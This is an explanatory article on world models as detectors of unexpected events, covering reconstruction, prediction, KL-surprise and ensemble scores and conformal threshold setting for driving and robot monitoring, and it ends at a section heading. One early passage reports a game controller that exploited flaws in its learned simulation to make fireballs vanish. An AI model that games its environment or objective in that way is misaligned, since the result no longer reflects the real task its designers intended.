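# World models as detectors of unexpected events outside reinforcement learning

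## World models, normality and the question of transfer

A world model is a neural network that compresses what a machine, such as a robot, a car or a video game player, senses into a small internal state, called the latent state, and predicts how that state will change, often given an action. Researchers developed such models mainly for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A world model trained on ordinary experience learns to predict what usually happens. In *Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues (2023) asked whether such a model could also detect unusual events on the road.

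### Why agents learn a model of the world

A reinforcement learning agent picks each action using a rule called a policy, which it improves over a great many tries by counting the reward its actions bring. These tries are cheap and safe in a game, but a half-trained robot can break things and a half-trained car can hurt people. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives this expense and danger as the reason for using a learned model, because the agent can practise inside it with little or no contact with the real environment.

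The idea goes back to 1990, when Jürgen Schmidhuber described a controller with an extra module that predicts future inputs from past inputs and actions. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, made it work on raw video frames. For a car-racing game, they recorded 10,000 runs of a car that acted at random. They trained a vision network to compress each frame into 32 numbers and a memory network to output a probability distribution over the next 32. A small controller chose the car's actions. It had only 867 parameters, compared with about 4.8 million in the other two networks combined. It averaged 906 points over 100 random tracks, where 900 counts as solving the game. With the vision network alone, the controller scored 632 and the car wobbled in sharp corners.

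In a second game, where monsters throw fireballs, the controller practised entirely inside the memory network's simulation. It then survived about 1,100 time steps in the real game, well over the 750 needed to count as a solution. In early runs, however, the controller exploited flaws in the simulation by moving in ways that made the fireballs vanish. When Ha and Schmidhuber removed almost all of the simulation's randomness, its monsters stopped shooting. The controller then lasted 2,086 steps in simulation but only 193 in the real game, fewer than a player pressing buttons at random. Ha and Schmidhuber trace such exploits mostly to states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. They also infer that when the memory network predicts badly, the agent has reached an unfamiliar part of the world. They wanted to use these prediction failures to reward exploration, but using them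 to trigger an alarm instead would produce an anomaly detector.

The next systems used their models to learn from less interaction and to handle longer tasks. PlaNet, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018), had no learned policy. At each step it searched in latent space for the action sequence with the highest predicted reward, and it needed on average 200 times less interaction than agents without a model. Dreamer, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in *Dream to Control* (2019), did learn a policy, training it on trajectories that the model generated. It averaged 823 points across 20 simulated control tasks after 5 million steps, while the best model-free agent reached 786 after 100 million. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the third Dreamer was the first algorithm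 to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch, without human data. Dreamer 4, described in Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap's *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), also collected diamonds, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, after training only on recordings of the game.

Researchers have since applied world models well beyond games. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) combines internet-scale video with only 62 hours of robot recordings to plan a robot arm's movements. The British company Wayve announced GAIA-1, a video model for driving, in 2023. *BoschDreams-7V* (2026) belongs to the same family and covers the whole view around the car. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, adapted Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to generate matching camera and lidar (laser-ranging) data. Its engineers generate scenes such as a tornado, an elephant in the road or a truck blocking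 the road the wrong way round, and test the driving software against them. Waymo's announcement concerns only simulation, so it leaves open whether a model that can generate such scenes could also recognise a real one.

### Three distributions, and one moment in a car

Write $o_t$ for the observation at time $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $s_t$ for the latent state. Three conditional probability distributions then describe a world model of the PlaNet and Dreamer kind:

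- the representation model infers the present state with the new observation in hand: $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$;
- the prediction model does so without it: $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$;
- the observation model turns a state back into an observation, such as a camera image: $p(o_t \mid s_t)$.

When a car follows a cyclist, the state $s_{t-1}$ summarizes the scene so far, including the gap to the bicycle and how fast it is closing. These quantities are unlabeled and spread across the entries of the state vector. The car then brakes lightly, which is the action $a_{t-1}$. Before the next camera frame arrives, the prediction model uses the old state and the action to compute a distribution over new states. In most of them the gap closes more slowly, and in a few the cyclist swerves. When the frame $o_t$ arrives, the representation model computes a second distribution from the same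 state and action, plus the frame. The observation model decodes a state from this second distribution into an image, which an engineer can compare with the real frame. The next step starts from the updated state.

To look further ahead, the system predicts without observations, feeding each predicted state back into the prediction model with the next planned action. Repeated sampling gives several possible futures. PlaNet splits the state into a deterministic part, which carries memory over many steps, and a random part, which lets the futures differ. Both parts proved necessary in PlaNet's experiments.

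Training ties the three distributions together. Leaving out the reward term, Dreamer's objective at each time step is to maximise

$$\ln p(o_t \mid s_t) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)\;\|\;p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\,\big].$$

The first term grows as the decoded image gets closer to the real frame. In the second term, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they coincide. The constant $\beta$ sets its weight. On the training data, the objective pushes the state inferred with the frame and the state predicted without it towards each other. It places no constraint on frames unlike the training data, so it is reasonable to hope for a large gap between the two states on strange frames, but training does not guarantee one.

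### Models that decode pixels and models that do not

Bogdoll and colleagues' definition of a world model requires that it can decode its representations back into observations. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), uses the term more broadly and includes the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA predicts the representation of the next observation and is not trained to produce its pixels.

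LeWorldModel, from Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, is a compact example. An encoder turns each frame into a vector, $z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t)$, and a predictor estimates the next one, $\hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t)$. The training loss is

$$\|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z).$$

With the first term alone, the network could map every frame to the same vector and predict that vector perfectly, a failure called collapse. The second term prevents this by pushing the whole batch of vectors, $Z$, towards a Gaussian distribution, so that different frames must map to different vectors. The model has 15 million parameters and trains without any reward on one graphics processor in a few hours.

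Predicting in latent space instead of pixels is attractive for detection. As *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) points out, a JEPA need not use capacity on changes in light and background, whereas a pixel decoder is penalized for errors in every leaf and reflection. But a detector working in latent space cannot flag what the encoder has discarded. If the encoder learns to ignore texture, black ice may leave no trace in $z_t$. A decoder does not guarantee that small details are preserved either. Bogdoll and colleagues show a road scene in which the cyclist is missing from the reconstruction by MILE, a driving world model.

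Standard JEPAs also differ from Dreamer in predicting a single point rather than a distribution. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) notes that their predictor is deterministic. If a van ahead may turn left or right, squared error pushes the predicted point towards the average of the two outcomes, so the prediction will be wrong whichever way the van turns. *VJEPA* (2026) adds a probability distribution to the architecture to fix this, but so far only in theory and in toy experiments.

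### Rare, out-of-distribution, abnormal, dangerous

A normality model is a model trained on ordinary data so that departures from it can count as anomalies. Discussions of unexpected events often conflate four properties, and it helps to separate them before asking whether a world model can serve as a normality model.

A lorry carrying a wind-turbine blade is a rare event, though there is nothing wrong with it. Few drivers meet one in a given year, but the recordings of a large fleet will contain hundreds. Snow on a palm-lined street, one of Waymo's simulated scenes, is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model trained only on data from warm cities, meaning that it comes from a different distribution than the training data. The same snow would be in distribution for a model trained on data from Oslo. A pedestrian in a Tyrannosaurus costume is an anomaly because people, or a stated definition,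 count it as abnormal, but it need not be OOD if the training recordings include Halloween. A car that brakes hard in front is a danger, even though hard braking is common in traffic data and nobody would call it abnormal.

An event is rare if it seldom occurs, OOD if it falls outside the training distribution, anomalous if people judge it abnormal, and dangerous if it could cause harm. A world model learns only from its training set, so any claim that it detects anomalies or dangers depends on these overlapping with what the training data make improbable. An early definition from the driving literature, quoted by Bogdoll and colleagues, combines several of these properties by describing a corner case as a "non-predictable relevant object/class in [a] relevant location". A world model's predictions can help identify what is non-predictable, but a person has to decide what is relevant.

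Driving researchers also sort corner cases by where they arise. Bogdoll and colleagues adopt a scheme with four layers.

| Layer | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The hardware or the physics of the measurement | Low sun blinds the camera |
| Content | Something visible in a single frame: the whole domain, one object, or a known object in an odd place | Fog; a sofa on the motorway; a parked car on a roundabout |
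| Temporal | A behaviour that shows only over several frames | A vehicle drifts into oncoming traffic |
| Method | The model or its training data | A tram confuses a network whose training data had no trams |

Unlike the other layers, the method layer depends on the system, so the tram can be a corner case for one network and routine for another. At the temporal layer, a world model should have an advantage over a single-image detector, because the drifting vehicle may look ordinary in a still frame.

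### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can be poor for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, so more data does not reduce it. In Ha and Schmidhuber's game, for example, a monster may or may not throw a fireball at a given instant, and their memory network represents this randomness with several alternative outcomes per step. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge and shrinks with relevant data. A month of winter recordings would remove much of it for the warm-city model.

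An anomaly detector mostly needs to measure epistemic uncertainty, which the spread of the predicted distribution does not isolate. One common technique, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random parts of the network, repeats the prediction and measures how much the results vary. Bogdoll and colleagues describe a world model, the Variational Recurrent Kalman Network, that uses dropout for epistemic uncertainty and the distribution over latent states for aleatoric uncertainty. They add that the state-space design in PlaNet and Dreamer overestimates aleatoric uncertainty, so the best-known world models may attribute to chance some uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge.

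### Counting hits and false alarms

A detector computes an anomaly score from its input and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The score is meant to rise as the input departs from normality. Suppose the detector scores 10,000 video frames, 100 of which contain an anomaly, and an engineer sets the threshold to catch 95 of those 100.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
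| Anomalous frames | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Normal frames | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |

FPR95 is the share of normal frames that the detector falsely flags at this setting, here 990 of 9,900, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 95 of 1,085, or about 9%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. The detector in the table has an AUROC of about 98% if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, even though more than nine in ten of its alarms are false.

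Average precision (AP) averages precision over all thresholds, weighting each threshold by the additional anomalies it catches. It depends strongly on how rare anomalies are. On 5,000 anomalous and 5,000 normal frames, the same detector with the same error rates gives 4,750 correct alarms and 500 false ones, a precision of 90%, while its AUROC and FPR95 stay the same. Guessing gives an AP of roughly 1% in the first test and 50% in the second, so an AP of 60% would be impressive in the first but only slightly better than guessing in the second.

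### What transfer would require

A world model is used outside reinforcement learning when it receives no reward and nobody is training a policy with it. It may still take actions as input. These can come from recordings of a human driver or from the car's planning software, which has already computed the next accelerations and steering angles. Bogdoll and colleagues propose feeding these planned actions to the model.

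Using world models outside reinforcement learning is a fairly small step, because they can learn largely without reward. In Ha and Schmidhuber's racing car, only the controller received the reward, while the vision and memory networks were trained without it. Tests that cut off DreamerV3's learning signals in turn showed that the agent relied mostly on the world model's unsupervised objective, which needs no reward. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Choromanska, 2026) tests driving world models without any trained policy. Each model rolls out a fixed list of candidate trajectories and picks the one that ends nearest a goal. With 256 candidates and goals 20 metres away on average, the new model came within 4.0 metres of the goal; with 8,192 candidates, it came within 2.8.

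These results show that the predictive half of an agent can be used on its own. But they concern control, where a model scores well by predicting ordinary consequences accurately. Detection instead requires the model to predict unusual events badly, which raises three questions that can have different answers.

Bogdoll and colleagues warn that recordings collected at scale contain unlabelled anomalies, and that a model trained on them learns to treat as normal what human testers call abnormal. They would build the training set in a simulator, where they could control region, weather, time of day, objects, actors and behaviour. If the set is too narrow, the model will treat ordinary events missing from it as abnormal.

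An anomaly score may not reflect what a world model has learned about normal conditions. A network can fit ordinary roads well and still give a low error for a sofa in the road. Bogdoll and colleagues themselves caution that well-trained autoencoders, the usual encoders in world models, can reconstruct things that were not in their training data.

A threshold set in one set of conditions may not work in another. If an engineer sets it using recordings of dry summer roads, it reflects only how normal scores vary on those roads. In the first snow, every score may rise, for an empty street as well as for a fallen cyclist, and setting a new threshold requires normal recordings made in snow.

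## How a world model gives an anomaly score

Detectors of road anomalies come in five kinds, and covering them all would normally take several networks. Bogdoll and colleagues proposed that one world model could do the work of all five in a single pass over the sensor data. They did not specify exactly how to compute an anomaly score from the model's outputs or what threshold should trigger an alarm, so most of the formulas come from other work on robots, exploration and video.

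### Five detectors in one network

A reconstructive detector compresses a frame, rebuilds it and flags the places where the copy is poor. A generative detector does the same, and also either measures how far the result lies from the training distribution or uses a second network that separates real images from generated ones. A predictive detector forecasts the next frame and compares the forecast with the actual frame. A confidence-based detector flags inputs with high network uncertainty, and a feature-based detector flags latent vectors that differ from those of normal data.

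A world model already contains the parts for each. Its encoder is usually a variational autoencoder, a network that turns an image into a probability distribution over latent vectors and learns by rebuilding the image, so it supports reconstructive and generative detection. The prediction model makes the forecasts. Both can supply uncertainty estimates, and the latent state serves as a feature vector. All these parts learn together from the same recordings, so they also share one definition of normality. Bogdoll and colleagues matched the five approaches to the kinds of anomaly in their layered scheme:

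| Approach | Whole domain, e.g. fog | Unknown object | Known object in an odd place | Odd behaviour over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructive | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Generative | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Predictive | – | – | – | yes |
| Confidence-based | yes | – | – | – |
| Feature-based | yes | – | – | – |

A "yes" marks an approach that would be the main means of detection, and an approach marked with a dash could still play a supporting role. Sensor faults are missing because the proposal concerns the car's surroundings. Reconstruction covers objects because it can give an error for every pixel. A latent vector or a confidence value describes the whole frame, so only a very large object would change it much. This also makes its alarms hard to interpret, since an unusual latent vector may mean fog or a lorry that fills the view. Error maps are ambiguous too, because a sofa on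 the motorway looks much like a car parked on a roundabout.

To look ahead, the model takes its future actions from the car's planner instead of a learned policy and samples $N$ possible futures:

$$\{\hat o^{\,n}_{1:T}\}_{n=1}^{N} \sim p(o_{1:T}\mid a_{0:T-1}).$$

The actions matter because the car's braking or steering changes the entire camera image. Given the planned actions, the model can predict that change, so the remaining error comes mostly from the rest of the scene. When the model predicts $N$ futures, a detector can measure the distance between the real outcome and the nearest one, so that a cyclist's swerve raises no alarm if any of the futures contained it.

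Bogdoll and colleagues set three conditions for testing such a detector:

- researchers need full control over both the training data and the evaluation data;
- the training data must contain no anomalies;
- people must define the anomalies in the evaluation data, and these must agree with the normality that the training data define.

Under the third condition, a snow scene can count as an anomaly only if the training data had no snow. Bogdoll and colleagues would therefore build both the training and evaluation data in a simulator. A fair comparison of two detectors also requires training them on the same dataset, which Bogdoll and colleagues say rarely happens.

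The paper reports no detection experiment. Its figures show what the driving model MILE reconstructs and predicts, and it presents as a hypothesis the idea that such a model will fail on behaviour missing from its training data. Bogdoll and colleagues knew of no earlier detector that applied a full world model to sensor data. The closest one, by Chakraborty and colleagues, used maps and vehicle trajectories and took no actions as input. The table therefore lists which approaches are expected to work.

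### Reconstruction error and prediction error

Let $\tilde o_t$ be the image that the model decodes from the state $s_t$, which already includes information from the frame $o_t$. The reconstruction error is

$$\|o_t-\tilde o_t\|^2,$$

the squared difference summed over all pixels. It requires the current frame, the encoder and the decoder, but no prediction.

Raw pixel differences penalize small shifts in brightness or position that no person would notice. For their driving detector, Bogdoll, Ollick and colleagues (2024), in *UMAD*, therefore add two other measures. The structural similarity index compares a small patch $x$ with its copy $\tilde x$:

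$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,\tilde x)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{\tilde x}+\kappa_1)(2\sigma_{x\tilde x}+\kappa_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{\tilde x}^2+\kappa_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{\tilde x}^2+\kappa_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ stands for a mean, $\sigma^2$ for a variance and $\sigma_{x\tilde x}$ for the covariance, while the constants $\kappa$ keep the division stable. Identical patches give 1, so one minus the index can serve as an anomaly score. The perceptual difference feeds both images through a network trained for image recognition and compares the outputs $F^i$ of its layers, each with $M_i$ elements:

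$$\sum_i \frac{1}{M_i}\,\big\|F^i(o_t)-F^i(\tilde o_t)\big\|_1 .$$

If a model's copy of an anomaly is good, no choice of distance will reveal the anomaly. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct anomalies far away from all normal data. For example, suppose the normal data are points close to the line $y=x$, with both coordinates between 0 and 1. A linear autoencoder that compresses each point to a single number learns to project points onto that line, so it rebuilds the point (1000, 1000) almost without error. Bouman and Heskes find related failures in non-linear autoencoders on tables and images. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) notes that researchers still do not understand well when such detectors are reliable.

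Prediction error uses a forecast in place of the copy. If $\hat o_t$ is the image decoded from the state that the model predicted before the frame arrived, and $\hat z_t$ and $z_t$ are the predicted and the encoded latent vectors, the two versions are

$$\|o_t-\hat o_t\|^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \|z_t-\hat z_t\|^2 .$$

Both versions require the previous state, the last action and the new frame. The latent version needs no decoder, so a JEPA can compute it. An autoencoder may accurately reconstruct a car in the wrong lane because the car is in its input, whereas a predictor has to predict the car's position from earlier frames. But the encoder may discard the information needed to detect an anomaly. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can have the same latent vector, and a filter must then treat them alike.

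### Log-probability and the change in belief

Suppose a model predicts a gap of 20 m to the car ahead, and the next observation shows 16 m. The squared error is 16 m², whether the predicted distribution was narrow or wide.

The negative log-probability, $-\ln p(o_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$, takes the width into account. For a Gaussian prediction with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals

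$$\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\sigma+\tfrac12\ln 2\pi .$$

With a standard deviation of 1 m, the observed gap is four standard deviations from the mean and the score is $8+0+0.92$, or about 8.9 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). With a standard deviation of 4 m, the score is $0.5+1.39+0.92$, or about 2.8 nats. The difference of about 6.1 nats means the narrower prediction gave the observed gap a probability density about 450 times lower than the wider one did. The scores have no absolute meaning, since measuring in centimetres would add 4.6 to both.

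If the standard deviation is fixed at 1, the formula reduces to half the squared error plus a constant, so it ranks events in the same order as squared error. *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* (2023) uses squared error as its measure of surprise for this reason. The log-probability is worth computing instead only when the model learns how predictable each situation is.

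Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, train such a model by minimizing the negative log-probability, to monitor a crane through cameras. Their score is a simpler relative of it, the error in units of the predicted standard deviation, averaged over a window of $N$ steps:

$$e_t=\frac1N\sum_{k=t-N}^{t-1}\frac{|s_{k+1}-\hat s_{k+1}|}{\hat\sigma_{k+1}} .$$

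For a single step, the gap example scores 4 with the narrow prediction and 1 with the wide one. Dividing by $\hat\sigma$ keeps noisy but ordinary moments from raising alarms, but it also lowers the score of errors in unfamiliar conditions if the model predicts a wide distribution there. The $\ln\sigma$ term in the full log-probability helps only a little, because a 4 m miss gets its lowest possible score when the standard deviation is 4 m, as it is in the wide prediction.

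The KL term from Dreamer's training objective can also serve as a score, because it measures how far the frame moves the model's belief about the state:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t)\;\|\;p(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,\big].$$

Researchers call this quantity Bayesian surprise. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (2021) uses it as a reward that draws an agent towards observations from which it gains information. A PlaNet or Dreamer model computes both distributions at every step anyway, so the score costs almost nothing and needs no decoder. For a belief $\mathcal N(\mu_q,\sigma_q^2)$ after the frame and $\mathcal N(\mu_p,\sigma_p^2)$ before it, the divergence is

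$$\ln\frac{\sigma_p}{\sigma_q}+\frac{\sigma_q^2+(\mu_q-\mu_p)^2}{2\sigma_p^2}-\frac12 .$$

Suppose that the frame moves the belief about the gap to a mean of 16 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The scores are then:

| Predicted gap | Squared error | Negative log density | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m, standard deviation 1 m | 16 | 8.9 nats | 8.3 nats |
| 20 m, standard deviation 4 m | 16 | 2.8 nats | 2.1 nats |

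The log-probability and the divergence are close here, and *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* likewise reports only slight differences after swapping one for the other. They can come apart when the encoder fails to register the event. Dreamer's training objective, with $\beta=1$, is a lower bound on the log-probability of the frame, which implies

$$-\ln p(o_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\;\le\;-\,\mathbb E\big[\ln p(o_t\mid s_t)\big]+\mathrm{KL},$$

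where the expectation runs over the belief after the frame. The first term on the right is a form of reconstruction error. A familiar car that drifts into the wrong lane changes the belief and raises the divergence. A strange object that the encoder cannot represent may leave the belief where it was and raise only the reconstruction error, so a detector that uses the divergence alone can miss it.

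Most detectors compare the divergence with a fixed threshold. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a bound that the model recomputes for each observation.

### Uncertainty about what comes next

The width of a predicted distribution can itself be the score. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, average the predicted standard deviations over all $D$ entries of the next latent state:

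$$\frac1D\sum_{j=1}^{D}\sigma_j .$$

In the gap example, this score is 1 or 4, and calculating it doesn't require the observed 16 m. Ward and colleagues expect this score to be more reliable than prediction error, because a prediction can be close to the outcome by chance even when the input is abnormal. However, the predicted width mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

An ensemble can separate the two. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, train $K$ networks from different starting weights to predict the next latent state from the current state and action. Each outputs a Gaussian $\hat f^k$. The score is the Jensen–Rényi divergence,

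$$u_{t+1}=H_\alpha\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K \hat f^k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K H_\alpha\big(\hat f^k\big),\qquad H_\alpha(p)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ln\int p(z)^\alpha\,dz,$$

with $\alpha=2$, for which a closed formula exists. $H_\alpha$ is the Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the spread of all predictions pooled together, and the second is the average spread of the individual predictions, which reflects randomness in the world. The difference is the part due to disagreement.

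If two networks both predict a gap of 20 m with a standard deviation of 4 m, the pooled variance is 16 m², but the score is exactly zero because both networks predict the same gap with the same uncertainty. If one instead predicts 16 m and the other 24 m, each with a standard deviation of 1 m, the pooled variance is 17 m², but the score is 0.69 nats, practically the maximum for two networks. A detector that used the pooled variance could hardly distinguish the two cases.

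Ensemble disagreement is still only a proxy for the world model's uncertainty. Seo and colleagues train the ensemble as a separate module, so it may not capture that uncertainty faithfully. They also caution that a prediction can be wrong even in a familiar situation.

### Density, distance and earlier predictions

A detector can also ignore the forecast and check whether the current latent vector resembles normal ones. Common scores are

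$$-\ln p_{\text{normal}}(z_t),\qquad \min_i\|z_t-z_i\|^2,\qquad \sqrt{(z_t-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z_t-\mu)} .$$

The first requires a density model fitted to normal latent vectors, and the second requires a stored set of these vectors, $z_i$. The third, the Mahalanobis distance, requires only their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and measures distance in standard deviations along each direction. Beddow and colleagues apply it to both the prediction error and a latent estimate of the crane's mechanical properties, using ten normal runs as the reference. Ward and colleagues cite earlier findings that density models can give anomalous inputs a high probability, because some of these models capture correlations between neighbouring pixels better than the content of the image.

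The remaining score uses forecasts of one moment made at different times. In *UMAD*, Bogdoll and colleagues average the absolute difference between $n$ past predictions of frame $t$ and the current reconstruction:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\hat o_{t\mid t-i}-\tilde o_t\big| .$$

If the scene develops as the model predicted, the forecasts from one, two and three steps back all look like the present. Because $\tilde o_t$ comes from the current frame, the formula cannot give a value until that frame arrives. A variant that compared only the past predictions with one another could give a value earlier.

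### Before the event or after it

| Score | What it needs at run time | Earliest possible warning |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Current frame, encoder, decoder | When the event is visible |
| Prediction error | Previous state, last action, current frame; a decoder for the pixel version | When the event is visible |
| Negative log-probability | The same, plus a predicted distribution | When the event is visible |
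| KL divergence | Beliefs before and after the current frame | When the event is visible |
| Predicted variance | Current state and planned actions | Before the event |
| Ensemble disagreement | The same, plus several predictors | Before the event |
| Latent density or distance | A latent vector and a model or store of normal ones | When visible; earlier if applied to predicted vectors |
| Disagreement among earlier predictions | Stored predictions, with or without the current frame | When visible; earlier without the current frame |

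A score that rises only when the event is visible can still come in time. For example, a child's first step off the kerb produces a prediction error before any collision. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) proposes measuring the delay from the first independently confirmed onset of the hazard to the first alert that a person or system can act on. Averaging the score over a window, as Beddow and colleagues do, makes it steadier but adds to this delay, as does the time taken to compute it. In tests by Ward and colleagues, the world-model scores took longest to compute, though every method ran more than nine times a second on a data-centre graphics processor.

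A world model's uncertainty can rise before a failure is visible. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that dropped a cable, and the model's predicted variance climbed steeply while the grippers still visibly held it. The variance also climbed during several aborted attempts to grab a cable, which were harmless but rare in the training data. No forecast can warn of an event that has no visible precursor. If a wheel comes off an oncoming lorry without any earlier sign, the first useful score is a prediction error.

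Predicting further ahead creates a more serious problem, because a world model's forecasts can return to familiar states when the real system has not. Seo and colleagues show a simulated car steering into a region that the training images never covered. As soon as it enters, the model's predicted images show it in a safe, familiar position elsewhere, so a density score on the predicted latent vector does not register anything unusual. Safety filters built on that score recognised only 56% of unsafe states. Adding the action to the density estimate raised this to 87%, and using ensemble disagreement raised it to 95%.

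Ensemble disagreement can fail in the same way over many steps. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) rolled Dreamer-type models forward for 50 steps on four simulated control tasks. Predictions that started from unfamiliar states drifted towards well-known regions of latent space, where the five ensemble members agreed again even though the forecast no longer matched the simulator. Models that work directly on positions and velocities became unstable instead, and their uncertainty stayed high. Berger and colleagues present their plots of this drift as observations, not definitive findings. They still regard disagreement as a good measure for single steps, so it is safer to use it for warnings about the next moment than about the next several seconds.

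### Setting the threshold

Small changes in the threshold can matter more than the choice of score. When Seo and colleagues raised their threshold by 0.3, the filter recognised 43% of unsafe states, down from 95%. When they lowered it by 0.3, the filter recognised 85% of safe states as safe, down from 93%.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from normal data alone. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the recipe for outliers, and for a limit of 5% false alarms it works as follows:

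1. An engineer collects 99 normal runs, such as test drives, that the model did not see in training.
2. The engineer reduces each run to one number. Ward and colleagues smooth the score over time and take its maximum.
3. With $n$ runs and a false-alarm limit $\alpha$, the threshold is the $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest number. Here that is $100\times0.95$, so the 95th smallest.
4. A new run raises an alarm if its number exceeds the threshold.

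*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives the reasoning in a short lemma about ranks. Suppose the new run is normal and the 100 runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. The new run's score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the 95th smallest of the other 99 scores only if it ranks between 96th and 100th, which has a probability of 5%. This requires no assumption about the distribution of the scores or the quality of the model.

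For the same reason, the guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that assigned random numbers to runs would also meet the guarantee, but would catch only about 5% of anomalies. An engineer who has recordings of failures can use them to limit the probability of missing a failure, as some latent safety filters do, but this limit holds only for failures like the recorded ones.

The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineer might have collected. The long-run false-alarm rate varies from set to set, following a Beta distribution, here $\mathrm{Beta}(5,95)$, and is between about 2% and 9% for nine sets out of ten. More runs narrow the range. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) calculates that, with 1,000 calibration points and a target of about 4%, the rate has about a 90% chance of falling between 3% and 5%.

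### When the guarantee fails

Exchangeability is a strong assumption for anything that moves through the world. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 3,000 frames from one stretch of motorway contain little more information about normal driving than a few dozen would, and a threshold set on them reflects that stretch of road. Ward and colleagues use one number per run because the runs may be exchangeable even though the frames within them are not. Seo and colleagues also use whole trajectories, but they let a chosen fraction of moments within each one exceed the threshold, so that a single noisy value does not decide the outcome. In both cases, the guarantee applies to whole trips. One normal trip in twenty may raise a false alarm, and the guarantee does not specify when during the trip this happens.

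Normal scores can also change predictably during a run. A robot arm's score may be low while it reaches for an object and higher while it grips. *Tri-Info* (2026) therefore stretches all successful runs to the same length and computes a separate threshold for each stage. This suits a repeated task, but a drive through a city has no standard sequence of stages.

Drift breaks the assumption between runs. Ward and colleagues list changes in the environment, in operators' behaviour, in worn hardware and in sensors as reasons why a guarantee from calibration data does not strictly hold in deployment. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* gives a bound on the damage. If calibration run $i$ has normalized weight $\tilde w_i$ and its distribution differs from today's by $\epsilon_i$, the false-alarm rate is at most

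$$\alpha+2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\,\epsilon_i .$$

The distance $\epsilon_i$, called total variation, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If all 99 runs count equally and each differs from today's conditions by only 0.1, the limit rises from 5% to about 25%. In practice nobody knows $\epsilon_i$ exactly, so engineers cannot use the bound to calculate a reliable limit for the first week of snow.

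The usual remedy is to give recent runs more weight or drop old ones. In a weather-forecasting example from the same work, a rolling window restored the intended error rate soon after an abrupt change in the data. A small window makes the threshold erratic because few runs are left to calculate it from. The remedy also adapts the threshold to faults as readily as to seasonal changes. If a camera lens becomes cloudy over several weeks and nobody labels those runs as faulty, their higher scores enter the window and push up the threshold, so the detector never raises an alarm about the lens.

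## Why a surprising event need not be an abnormal one

Calibration limits how often normal events raise an alarm. A detector is useful only if abnormal events also score higher than normal ones. Both theory and experiments with image models give reasons why they may not, though some of these results concern models of single images and apply to world models only by analogy, while others cover world models directly.

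### Unfamiliar images with a high likelihood

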